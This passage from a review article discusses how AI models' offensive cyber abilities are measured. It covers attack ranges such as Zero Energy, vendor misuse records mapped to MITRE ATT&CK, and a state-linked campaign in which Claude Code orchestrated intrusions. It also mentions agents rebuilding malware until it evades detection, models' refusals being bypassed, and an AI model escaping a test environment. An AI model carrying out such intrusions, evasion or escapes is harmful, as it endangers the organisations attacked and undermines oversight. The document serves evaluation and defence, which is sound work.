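In a later report by the AI Security Institute, a newer version of Mythos finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With so few runs, the rise from three to six could be chance. But the newer Mythos was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

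The results also depend on the token budget, which limits how long a model can keep going. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their progress rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. A report that a model "can't get past step 18" should therefore include the token budget.

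### Zero Energy, a hardened network

By December 2026, two OpenAI models had solved a harder range, Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no attack route built in by its designers, so it has no set number of steps, and a run either succeeds or fails.

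*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems form three separate Windows environments. The defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a special workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection (security software on individual machines). The model starts on an attacker's machine with a network connection but no login details. It has to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research systems' main administrator account.

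| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The institute noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

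Some press coverage compared the five-hour run with five months of human work, but Thesis9 points out that the institute spent those five months designing, building and securing the range. Neither Thesis9 nor Zorz gives a time for human attackers on this range, whereas The Last Ones has an estimate of 20 hours.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this network, where the true success rate is probably at least 78% (the 95% confidence bound). But all twelve runs took place on a single network, as did the trials in SECCODEPLT's simulated company.

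According to Zorz, the models got in by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. The institute hadn't seen this on its earlier ranges. In MHBench, by contrast, the exploits came from a library.

The test was also easier than a real attack in several ways:

- Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security team watched the network or responded.
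- The institute had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. This may have helped an attacker who was after a password hash.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A misconfigured router let the models pass off their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

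Thesis9 notes that the small network, which had no cloud services or real users, gave an attacker less to search through but also fewer ways in. Internet access was off, a sensible precaution after an AI model had escaped from another test environment that summer.

The models' cyber safeguards were also off, so Zero Energy measures what the models can do without them. A member of the public who asked for the same attack would first have to get past the models' refusals. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

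### Booz Allen's index and the effect of a harness

The institute compared three models on Zero Energy. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) compares 18 models, half American and half Chinese. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cyber defence, uses the report to urge the United States to speed up investment in AI-based defence and offence. That is a reason to be careful with its claims about crossed thresholds, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

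Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index is the average of two scores. One measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities in compiled software without seeing the source code. The other measures how far it gets in an attack on a Windows-based company network, with and without a stolen login. The attack has seven stages: reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and control of the domain (the system that manages the company's accounts). Booz Allen awards points for what it can confirm in the network's own logs, which is a good safeguard against false claims of success in a model's output.

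Anthropic's Claude Mythos came first with 74 for vulnerabilities and 86 for the attack, for an index of 80. It was the only model to complete the full attack. Booz Allen writes that four models gained control of the domain, four more got as far as lateral movement, and two as far as credential access. All but one got into the network. Three of the four that gained control of the domain probably needed the stolen login, which would explain why only Mythos completed the full attack. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that every model except Mythos failed the test without the login.

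This ranking dates from early September 2026. Booz Allen has since published an addendum with newer models, and its revised rankings replace the original ones where they differ. Mythos's 80 is therefore a baseline, and citing it as the current lead would be a mistake.

A more basic problem with the ranking is that Booz Allen tested the models without a menu of tools or supporting software, to measure what each could do alone. When the firm then gave the 15th-place model an attack harness, that model matched the leader, Constantin reports. Because attackers can copy and share a harness, a ranking of models without one is a poor guide to which would be most dangerous in their hands.

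This result doesn't give a new ranking, however, because only one of the 18 models had a harness. Mythos might also have improved with the same harness, although it had less room to do so. A fair comparison would give the harness to all 18.

MHBench comes closer to that. For the models of 2025, the harness made more difference than the model. With the Incalmo harness, each of the ten models tested, including the small ones, succeeded on six to nine of the same ten networks. With a plain command line, the larger models succeeded on only two. On the Equifax network, the small Claude Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo copied 25 databases, while the much stronger Sonnet 4 without it got one file.

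The substation tools in CritBench had a similar effect. A harness supplies skills that a model lacks, so it tends to help weak models most and to bunch scores near the top. Its benefit should shrink as models gain those skills. Mythos's result without a harness suggests that this has begun, but the jump from 15th place shows that it was far from complete in September.

### RAND's comparison of novices and agents

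The change from chatbots to agents also affects how much skill a human attacker needs. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports on two rounds of tests by RAND, an American research institute. In the first, people with varying technical backgrounds had eight hours to try to solve capture-the-flag challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

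In the second round, the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with stalled processes. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code now has access to these skills. That is plausible, but no novices took part in the second round. The models were also newer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from letting them act on their own. This distinction hardly matters for judging what an unskilled person can do today, but it does matter for explaining why they can do it.

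The challenges were also much narrower than an attack on a whole network, and the results are per challenge. An agent saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target. This could happen on ranges too. Unless testers reset the machines after every run, a later success may be partly due to an earlier attempt.

### One route is enough

None of these exercises scores models by ATT&CK technique:

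| Exercise | What the main score counts | Relation to ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench | Valuable assets taken from each network | The five task types resemble tactics, but the score doesn't separate them |
| The Last Ones | Steps or milestones completed | By stage of one fixed attack |
| Zero Energy | Whether the model got the administrator's password hash | None |
| Cyber Weapon Index | Furthest of seven stages, averaged with a vulnerability score | By stage; five stages correspond to tactics of the same name |
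| RAND's tests | Challenges solved | None |

An attacker needs only one route and has reason to choose the easiest, so a completed attack doesn't prove that the model has mastered everything an attacker does. The Equifax attack involved scanning, breaking into a web server, controlling it, finding passwords, moving to the databases and exfiltrating the data. Depending on how these steps are labelled, they cover six to eight of ATT&CK's fifteen tactics, most of them with a single technique. Taking all 48 databases instead of one raises the score but mostly requires repeating the same steps.

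In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated technology company with 30 hosts, whose weaknesses included default passwords and passwords shared between services. In its best run, the agent gained full control of 11 hosts in 4 hours and 11 minutes. It had discovered only 13, so the paper counts the network as conquered, although the agent never found the other 17 hosts and had no reason to look for them.

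The designers had meant the models to break into Zero Energy's outer machines first, but the misconfigured router let the models reach the internal services without doing so. Their perfect record therefore provides less evidence about Initial Access than the institute had planned. For the next version, the institute plans some runs that begin outside the network and others in which the attacker is already inside.

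Ranges without active defenders leave whole columns of the matrix untested. The AI Security Institute says its earlier ranges had neither defenders nor penalties for setting off alerts, so a noisy attack scored as well as a quiet one. Attackers on those ranges didn't need any techniques from the Stealth or Defense Impairment columns. Zero Energy's endpoint protection makes it a partial test of level 7, but software that nobody monitors is a much weaker opponent than a security team. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* uses a better design, running the same scenarios with and without an AI agent defending the network. Sperisen and colleagues also want tests with active defenders, but warn that these cost more to build and that the results will depend on the defenders' skill.

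GPT-6 Astra's other results are the clearest sign that a model can complete an attack on one hard network and still fail at many other hard tasks. The model beat Zero Energy in every completed run, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86 of 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a set based on real systems of varying difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The challenges aren't a sample of ATT&CK techniques, so the 62% that Astra left unsolved doesn't measure how many techniques it lacks.

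Failures can understate a model's ability. If a model gets stuck at step 18 of The Last Ones, it never attempts the remaining 14, some of which it might have done easily. A low score by stage can therefore come from a single missing skill. Booz Allen's use of a stolen login helps because a model that can't break in can still be tested on what it can do once inside.

### The case for counting only completion

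There is a good argument that the range of techniques an attacker knows matters little for judging risk. A company that has lost its research data gains little from learning that the attacker knew only a dozen. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI's highest risk level for cybersecurity, "Critical", includes the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Neither the AI Security Institute nor the UK's National Cyber Security Centre needed a table of techniques to assess the Zero Energy result. The Institute considers it evidence that the Astra models meet OpenAI's criterion, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

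ATT&CK scores can also miss the most worrying abilities. The catalogue covers only techniques that attackers have already used, so testing a model on those techniques one by one doesn't show whether it can invent a new way past a hardened service.

This argument is convincing for deciding whether a model needs strict safeguards, because a single successful attack on a well-defended network, carried out without help, is better evidence of danger than working code for a hundred separate techniques. It is less certain how well the result carries over to other networks. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, concludes that existing multi-host benchmarks are too small, simple and static to support general claims about large company networks. A model that got in through a faulty router may fail once someone fixes the router, unless it had other ways in.

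Completion also doesn't distinguish between models that always succeed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every attempt at Zero Energy and differ there only in time and cost. A defender also needs to see the steps of an attack, not only whether it succeeded, to know which control would have stopped it.

Testers could provide much of this from existing runs by publishing the techniques that each successful run relied on. Labelling logs is error-prone, as the work on generated malware showed, but the tester at least knows that the steps leading to the goal worked.

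## Records of real misuse mapped to ATT&CK

Ranges and challenges test models on tasks set by researchers, but AI developers also have records of what real attackers asked their models to do. Anthropic has sorted a year of these records by ATT&CK technique, and Google DeepMind has used a larger collection to choose which attacks to test.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned other accounts in that period, but the paper includes only those with enough detail to label.

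For each account, they summarised the activity, picked out the behaviours in the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. They used version 18 for the whole year, although MITRE released it only in October 2025. That was the right choice, because switching versions partway through could have looked like a change in the attackers' behaviour.

The result was 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all fourteen tactics of ATT&CK version 18. The 482 must include sub-techniques, since 99% of the observations concern the Enterprise matrix, which then had only 216 top-level techniques. An "observation" is probably one technique used by one account, however often, because the average of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 distinct techniques. If so, someone who asked for one keylogger counts the same as someone who asked for fifty.

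Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks:

| Behaviour | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (tactic) | 84.4% |
| Develop Capabilities (T1587) | 69.0% |
| Malware development (T1587.001, part of T1587) | 67.3% |
| Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System (T1005) | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses (T1562) | 54.9% |
| Privilege Escalation and Impact (tactics) | 22.5% |
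| Lateral Movement (tactic) | 6.5% |

Lateral Movement, Privilege Escalation, Exfiltration and Impact together made up only 8.7% of the observations. Attacks on Active Directory and cloud infrastructure, both common in real intrusions, were also fairly rare. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers rely on models more before a break-in than after it.

An attacker has to break in before moving to a second machine, and many attempts end before that, so the 6.5% figure for lateral movement doesn't show that models are bad at it or that attackers find them less useful there. To tell whether 6.5% is low, we would need to know what share of attackers get that far without AI.

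The malware label is also very broad, because it covers building any malicious program, whatever the program does. A request for a tool that spreads through a network could count as malware development, lateral movement or both, depending on how the summary describes it.

The percentages will be hard to compare with newer data because MITRE retired two of the table's labels, Defense Evasion and Impair Defenses, five weeks before the study came out. Someone would have to relabel the accounts to find out how many fall under Stealth and how many under Defense Impairment.

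### What the records leave out

The study covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could document. It may miss people who made only innocent-looking requests, and it leaves out those banned after one blunt message because they left too little to label. It also excludes attackers who run downloadable models on their own machines.

Attackers who appear in one vendor's records may also have used other vendors' models. In a breach of Mexican government systems, VentureBeat reports, the attackers turned to ChatGPT for advice on lateral movement when Claude "hit a wall". If others did the same, the 6.5% understates how often attackers get help from AI with lateral movement. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* argues that only AI vendors can see enough of this misuse to report on it. That is probably right, but each vendor sees only the misuse of its own models.

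An account isn't necessarily one attacker, either. A group can use several accounts, and several people can share one.

A request also doesn't prove that the model produced working code. Guru and colleagues don't report running any of the programs, and they give no refusal rate. An account in the malware row may have received a finished tool or a script that crashed. Most of these observations therefore don't establish even a level 4 result (the code runs) by the standards of the laboratory tests.

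The labels are another source of error because they come from summaries. A summary may skip routine steps, such as listing the files on a machine, and a long summary is likely to mention more techniques than a short one. The study gives no error rate for the labels, though a second team could have provided one by labelling a sample of the accounts.

The records do show demand for help with malware, which no benchmark could have revealed. At least 560 accounts sought such help in a single year.

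### A risk score that adds instead of multiplying

Guru and colleagues also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. It combines the attacker's threat profile with how much the model helped and how much damage the activity did or could have done (its impact). Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

When risk factors are multiplied, the risk is zero if any factor is zero. This works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack fails if any factor is missing. Guru and colleagues wanted to find the cases that deserve attention, so they added the factors instead. One of their examples is a person with clear malicious intent who builds working malware with Claude but has no known victim. Multiplication would score this person zero, although Anthropic would want to catch the case before there is a victim.

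Suppose, for simplicity, that the three components each run from 0 to 1 and count equally. The malware author gets 0.9 for threat profile, 0.8 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. The average is 0.57, or 57 out of 100, while the product is 0.

Because the score is a sum, a high value on one component can make up for a low value on another. A notorious state-sponsored group that got trivial help from Claude could score as high as a beginner who got a great deal of help, so the score isn't a clean measure of how much the AI helped. Guru and colleagues say it measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether the attack will work.

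The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (r = 0.27), explaining about 7% of the variation. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because the counts depend partly on how detailed the summaries are. Skill made little difference to the number of techniques. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20.

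Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this difference may come from how the score is calculated, because moving through a network usually implies a victim, and having a victim raises the impact component.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. If the accounts are split roughly evenly between the halves, the rise is too large to be due to chance. Guru and colleagues see more attackers using Claude for hands-on work inside networks, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

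Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise. Suppose that each half-year has 1,000 low-risk attackers and 500 higher-risk ones. In the first half, Anthropic catches and documents 20% of both groups, which gives 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, so 33% are higher-risk. In the second half, it still documents 20% of the low-risk group but 50% of the higher-risk group. That gives 200 low-risk and 250 higher-risk accounts, so 56% are higher-risk, although the attackers haven't changed. Anthropic would have had to become two and a half times as good at documenting higher-risk attackers, which is a lot for half a year. Some of the rise is therefore probably real, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

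The changes in individual techniques are weaker evidence. Account Discovery rose by 8.9% and Automated Exfiltration by 6.2%, while Phishing fell by 8.6% and Develop Capabilities by 12%. If these are relative changes, the rise in Account Discovery could be from 100 accounts to 109, which could easily be chance. In the shorter account, Anthropic presents the changes as a move from breaking into networks towards working inside them. The full study more cautiously describes the shift as subtle and says that the concentration on the early stages of an attack remained stable all year.

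### The November 2025 espionage campaign

The study discusses a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and considers likely to be Chinese state-sponsored. In September 2025, the group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Some of the attacks succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November.

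The group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and connected it to open-source attack tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving models access to software. Claude ran the tools, interpreted the results and made many of the decisions about what to do next. According to VentureBeat, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used. Several low-risk attackers used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that technique counts don't capture what made the group dangerous, which was that an AI agent joined the techniques into a whole attack. ATT&CK has no ID for this kind of orchestration, so the same commands get the same labels whether a person types them or an agent chooses and runs them.

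This is a convincing criticism of technique counts, but the score of 100 adds little to it. The score includes the attacker's profile and the impact, so a state-sponsored group that broke into government agencies would have scored high even if people had typed every command. The technique count also did set the group apart from most of the others, since 30 is nearly twice the median.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes autonomous operations "with human supervision", and Forrester considers the attack not quite autonomous. People split the attacks into separate tasks and approved the theft of data. A few such decisions can matter more than thousands of commands, so the 80% to 90% figure doesn't measure how much the campaign depended on AI.

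One could also object that ATT&CK has never had an ID for a human attacker's planning. MITRE built the catalogue to describe what attackers do, and an agent's port scan may look much like a person's, apart from its speed. The lack of an ID for planning matters mainly to people who use the catalogue to rank attackers or models.

Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing tactics and cover agentic behaviour. A simpler solution might be to record whether a person or a model chose each technique in an attack, and which of them carried it out. MITRE's OCCULT framework already separates models that advise a human from those that act alone.

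### MITRE's version of the same campaign

MITRE has an entry for the campaign too. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, a machine-readable copy, shows that the entry was part of version 19. The human-readable page, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, and they differ from Anthropic's:

| | Anthropic's mapping | MITRE's mapping |
|---|---|---|
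| Techniques | 30 | 26 entries, under 22 top-level techniques |
| Tactics | 13 of 14 (version 18) | At most 10 of 15 (version 19) |
| SSH (T1021.004) | Yes | No |
| Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) | Yes | No |
| Archive Collected Data (T1560) | Yes | No |

MITRE's summary of the campaign mentions lateral movement, but none of the 26 entries belongs to that tactic. Both mappings could be right, because MITRE cites Anthropic's public report, while Anthropic could draw on its own account records. But when two careful organisations differ this much over one well-known case, small differences between attackers' technique counts mean very little. This weakens any ranking by technique count, as well as the claim that GTG-1002's count was ordinary.

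Two of MITRE's entries refer to AI. One records that the group obtained access to an AI tool, and the other, Generate Content (T1683), covers the reports that Claude wrote as the attack progressed. Neither ID indicates who directed the attack, but readers can learn this from the written descriptions, where MITRE usually begins by stating that the adversary used Claude Code for that step.

Anthropic says it is discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could cover such behaviour. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection as new in version 20. In these attacks, the intruder feeds instructions to somebody else's AI system, so the AI is the target of the attack, not its organiser. In its release notes, MITRE mentions no cross-cutting category like the one Guru and colleagues proposed.

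MITRE also runs ATLAS, a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes how a team mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The team diagrammed the flow of each attack to find the techniques that attackers depend on. Unlike a list of technique IDs, a flow diagram preserves the order of the steps, but it would still need a note of who chose that order.

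### Cases with known victims

The 832 accounts provide frequencies but few outcomes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in detail, including some AI-assisted attacks that worked against real organisations. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical, so they can't be used to estimate rates.

One Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If so, the agents changed and rebuilt it until it went undetected. This is closer to level 7, success against active defences, than a single antivirus scan of a program that may not run. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the rebuilt malware later succeeded.

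In another case, criminals suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group used AI agents for nearly all of the work of breaking into a software provider and targeting its customers. In about 34 hours, the attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers' environments.

Anthropic also reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by free software that reproduces much of the set-up. Google issued a similar warning about agentic attack tools in November 2026 (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*). If orchestration becomes this common, an ATT&CK ID for it would soon apply to a large share of attacks. The ID would still help defenders describe those attacks but would no longer distinguish the most dangerous groups.

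### Google DeepMind's use of misuse records to choose tests

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, used records of misuse to decide what to test. The Google DeepMind team started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. Attackers had asked for help with researching known vulnerabilities, adding encryption to malware and writing more persuasive fraud emails, among other things. The team went from these records to a set of tests in four steps:

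1. They chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, man-in-the-middle attacks, SQL injection, zero-day attacks and cross-site scripting.
2. They looked for bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most time, effort or expertise. For this they used incident data from the security firm Mandiant and experts' cost estimates for past attacks.
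3. They selected 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges that test the skills needed at those bottlenecks.
4. They ran a model on the challenges to judge how far it could reduce an attacker's costs.

This approach fills two of the gaps in ATT&CK, which has no weights and no difficulty scale. Automating something that every attacker already finds easy barely changes the cost of an attack, but a model that does months of expert work in a day could make an attack affordable for many more people. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation with a basket of goods, where the goods are typical attacks and the prices are what attackers must spend on them.

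The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including 4 of 8 easy ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often failed through simple errors in its commands or by repeating minor variations of a generic approach. The success rates by skill were:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and attribution) | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
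| Information gathering | 11.11% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations neglect evasion and persistence, where models show considerable potential. This conclusion rests on small numbers. The success rates of 11.11% and 6.25% are what one success in 9 and one in 16 would give, in which case one more success would double either rate. The model could also issue only 30 commands per challenge. The results are obsolete as a measure of current AI because newer models have taken over whole test networks, but the method for choosing the tests is much less outdated.

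A success rate doesn't measure how much time a model saves an attacker. A model that solves 30% of malware challenges might save almost no time if checking its failures takes as long as writing the code. To estimate the saving, a tester would have to time people doing the same work with and without the model.

The DeepMind figures can't be compared stage by stage with Anthropic's because Rodriguez and colleagues sort techniques by the seven phases of the Cyber Kill Chain. They place Kerberoasting, for example, under Exploitation, whereas ATT&CK lists it under Credential Access. The underlying records also differ, since Google's misuse data covers known, well-resourced groups from more than 20 countries that used Gemini, while Anthropic's covers accounts whose users range from beginners to state-sponsored groups.

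Past misuse is also an incomplete guide to what needs testing, because attackers tend to ask for what current models do well. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their attack types for this reason, and they don't select them by frequency alone. In Anthropic's data, lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker, but a test set weighted only by how many accounts used each tactic would include very little of it.

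## Reviews of how much of ATT&CK the tests cover

Few benchmark designers have said how much weight each tactic should get, and their tasks are distributed very unevenly. *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* (Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, 2025) shows how six penetration testing benchmarks divide their tasks among the fourteen Enterprise tactics of the time. Penetration testing means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

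### Six benchmarks sorted by tactic

The team from KU Leuven and Belgium's Royal Military Academy used the designers' own labels for five of the benchmarks. MHBench had no labels and its code wasn't yet public, so the team mapped it to ATT&CK from descriptions of the ten networks it then had.

They grouped some tactics by when an attacker needs them. Initial compromise covers Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Initial Access. Post-compromise covers Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement and Collection, which all require a foothold. The other seven tactics are in neither group because attackers can start using them during or soon after the break-in and return to them later.

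| Benchmark | Initial compromise | Post-compromise | Lateral Movement | Resource Development | Tactics with at least 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | 69% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 6 of 14 |
| NYU-CTF-Bench | 7% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10 of 14 |
| 3CB | 13% | 33% | 7% | 0% | 13 of 14 |
| GoAD | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 4 of 14 |
| AutoAttacker | 28% | 28% | 6% | 5% | 11 of 14 |
| MHBench | 17% | 42% | 11% | 0% | 10 of 14 |

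Missotten and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks neglect what happens after a break-in, but this depends heavily on which tactics count as post-compromise. They leave out Credential Access and Discovery, which account for 80% of the tasks in GoAD (Game of Active Directory), a practice network of Windows servers. Counting these two tactics would raise the post-compromise share from 10% to 90% for GoAD and from 42% to 70% for MHBench. AI-Pentest-Benchmark would reach only 22%, so the criticism of that benchmark holds whether or not they are counted.

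The percentages are also based on few tasks. One challenge makes up 7% of 3CB, and GoAD's shares are all multiples of 10%, which is consistent with a total of ten labels. The differences between 6%, 7%, 10% and 11% for lateral movement therefore mean little, though the two zeros are more informative.

A task labeled with an ATT&CK tactic isn't necessarily realistic. In NYU-CTF-Bench, 11% of the tasks are labeled persistence, but Missotten and colleagues suspect that this describes how the puzzles work and has little to do with keeping a foothold in a company network. They still consider mapping tasks to ATT&CK the minimum for comparing benchmarks.

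### Eighteen testbeds and their baselines

Happe and Cito's *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* reviewed how testbeds were built and used in 19 papers from 2023 to May 2025, which described 18 systems. The median testbed had 15 tasks, and all but two targeted single machines. AutoAttacker's designers built a network, but Happe and Cito classify it as single-machine because each task attacks only one computer. The 6% of its tasks labelled as lateral movement may therefore involve much less movement between machines than the label suggests.

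None of the testbeds came with a figure for how much of the field it covered. Designers often mapped their tasks to ATT&CK or another list but didn't report which parts of the list had no task. For some testbeds, nobody could reliably identify these gaps. GoAD, for example, has five Windows servers and 30 user accounts, with dozens of possible attack routes and no authoritative list of them, so a tester can count the accounts an agent takes over but can't tell what share of the weaknesses it found.

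Undocumented routes also let a model avoid the skill under test. In early work on a Linux training machine, Happe and Cito found that models kept using the same simple weaknesses. They later built a separate machine for each class of vulnerability. This setup forces a model to use the intended vulnerability, but it no longer tests whether the model can choose between routes.

The papers reported results for intermediate steps for only 6 of the 18 systems. Baselines were also limited. Seven papers compared their system with another language-model prototype, and five of those used PentestGPT. Two compared theirs with conventional security tools, and the review's overview lists a human baseline for only one. Without such comparisons, readers can't tell from a success rate of, say, 40% whether a model gives attackers anything that a free scanner doesn't.

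A simple baseline can considerably change how a result is interpreted. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* compared 13 specialised attack systems with two general coding agents given minimal instructions. The coding agents scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the specialised systems. Comparing a specialised system only with PentestGPT would not have shown this.

Most of the papers that reported a number of runs used five or fewer. Happe and Cito recommend at least five, based on the average they found rather than on a calculation of how many runs a comparison needs. A model that succeeds in all five runs could still have a true success rate as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

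### Newer benchmarks fill particular gaps

Nobody appears to have repeated the six-benchmark mapping for the 2026 benchmarks. Papers that introduce new benchmarks describe gaps in the old ones, but their authors have an interest in finding gaps that their own work fills.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that most benchmarks concentrate on reproducing vulnerabilities and don't fully cover lateral movement. When tasks continue after a break-in, the networks tend to be small and the attack paths fixed. The paper names The Last Ones as an exception, but notes that the AI Security Institute designed it for its own measurements, not as an open benchmark. AgentCyberRange adds a set of tasks in which agents start from a foothold and must combine discovery, stolen credentials, privilege escalation and lateral movement.

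*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further and says that existing benchmarks don't cover command and control or exploit chaining (combining several vulnerabilities). This is too strong for command and control, which accounts for 7% of 3CB's tasks and 3% of NYU-CTF-Bench's. Exploit chaining isn't an ATT&CK tactic, so a benchmark could test every tactic without testing it. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* did include an exploit-chaining challenge, and only about one run in six completed the chain.

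The tests vary as much in breadth as in subject matter. *Your Harness is Not Secure* (2025), a benchmark of command-line agents, covers 77 techniques across 10 tactics, all on one version of Linux. 3CB covers more tactics but at most 15 techniques.

*CyberPersistBench* instead tests one tactic, Persistence, in depth. In 3CB's Persistence challenge, the agent adds a login key and reads a file. In CyberPersistBench, the foothold has to survive after the testers revoke the original login, restart services and, in many tasks, reboot the machine. It also mustn't damage the machine's legitimate services. A coverage table would mark Persistence as covered by both benchmarks despite these differences. In CyberPersistBench, success fell most, by 12 to 23 percentage points, between writing a valid configuration and getting the operating system to accept it.

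The benchmark also has 128 tasks with security controls switched on, such as digital signature checks. Agents solved 5.5% to 13.3% of these, compared with 27.6% to 42.4% of the main set in the same harness. The main set includes some tasks that have no standard defence, so the controls may not account for the whole difference.

"Coverage" can also describe the model instead of the test. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) defines it as the breadth of scenarios that an agent can solve. It lists GPT-4o's coverage on one ATT&CK-based benchmark as 100% because the model solved all 15 scenarios. A reader could easily take this to mean that the benchmark tested all of ATT&CK.

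### Do attackers spend 80% of their time on lateral movement?

Missotten and colleagues compare the benchmarks with a claim that attackers spend about 80% of their time on lateral movement. If that figure is right, the share of benchmark tasks that involve lateral movement, 0% to 11%, looks far too small. The claim comes from a 2016 white paper by Smokescreen, a security vendor. The white paper is no longer available at its original address, so readers can't check which attacks it covered or how the time was measured.

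The same argument cites two better-documented figures, which only partly support it. In 2023, attackers took an average of five days to exploit a vulnerability, and in 2024, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. The five days are counted from the release of a patch, so they don't measure how long it takes to break into a particular network. The 11 days include everything intruders do once inside and any time they spend waiting. That median was 205 days in 2014, which suggests that a time estimate from 2016 describes much slower attacks than today's.

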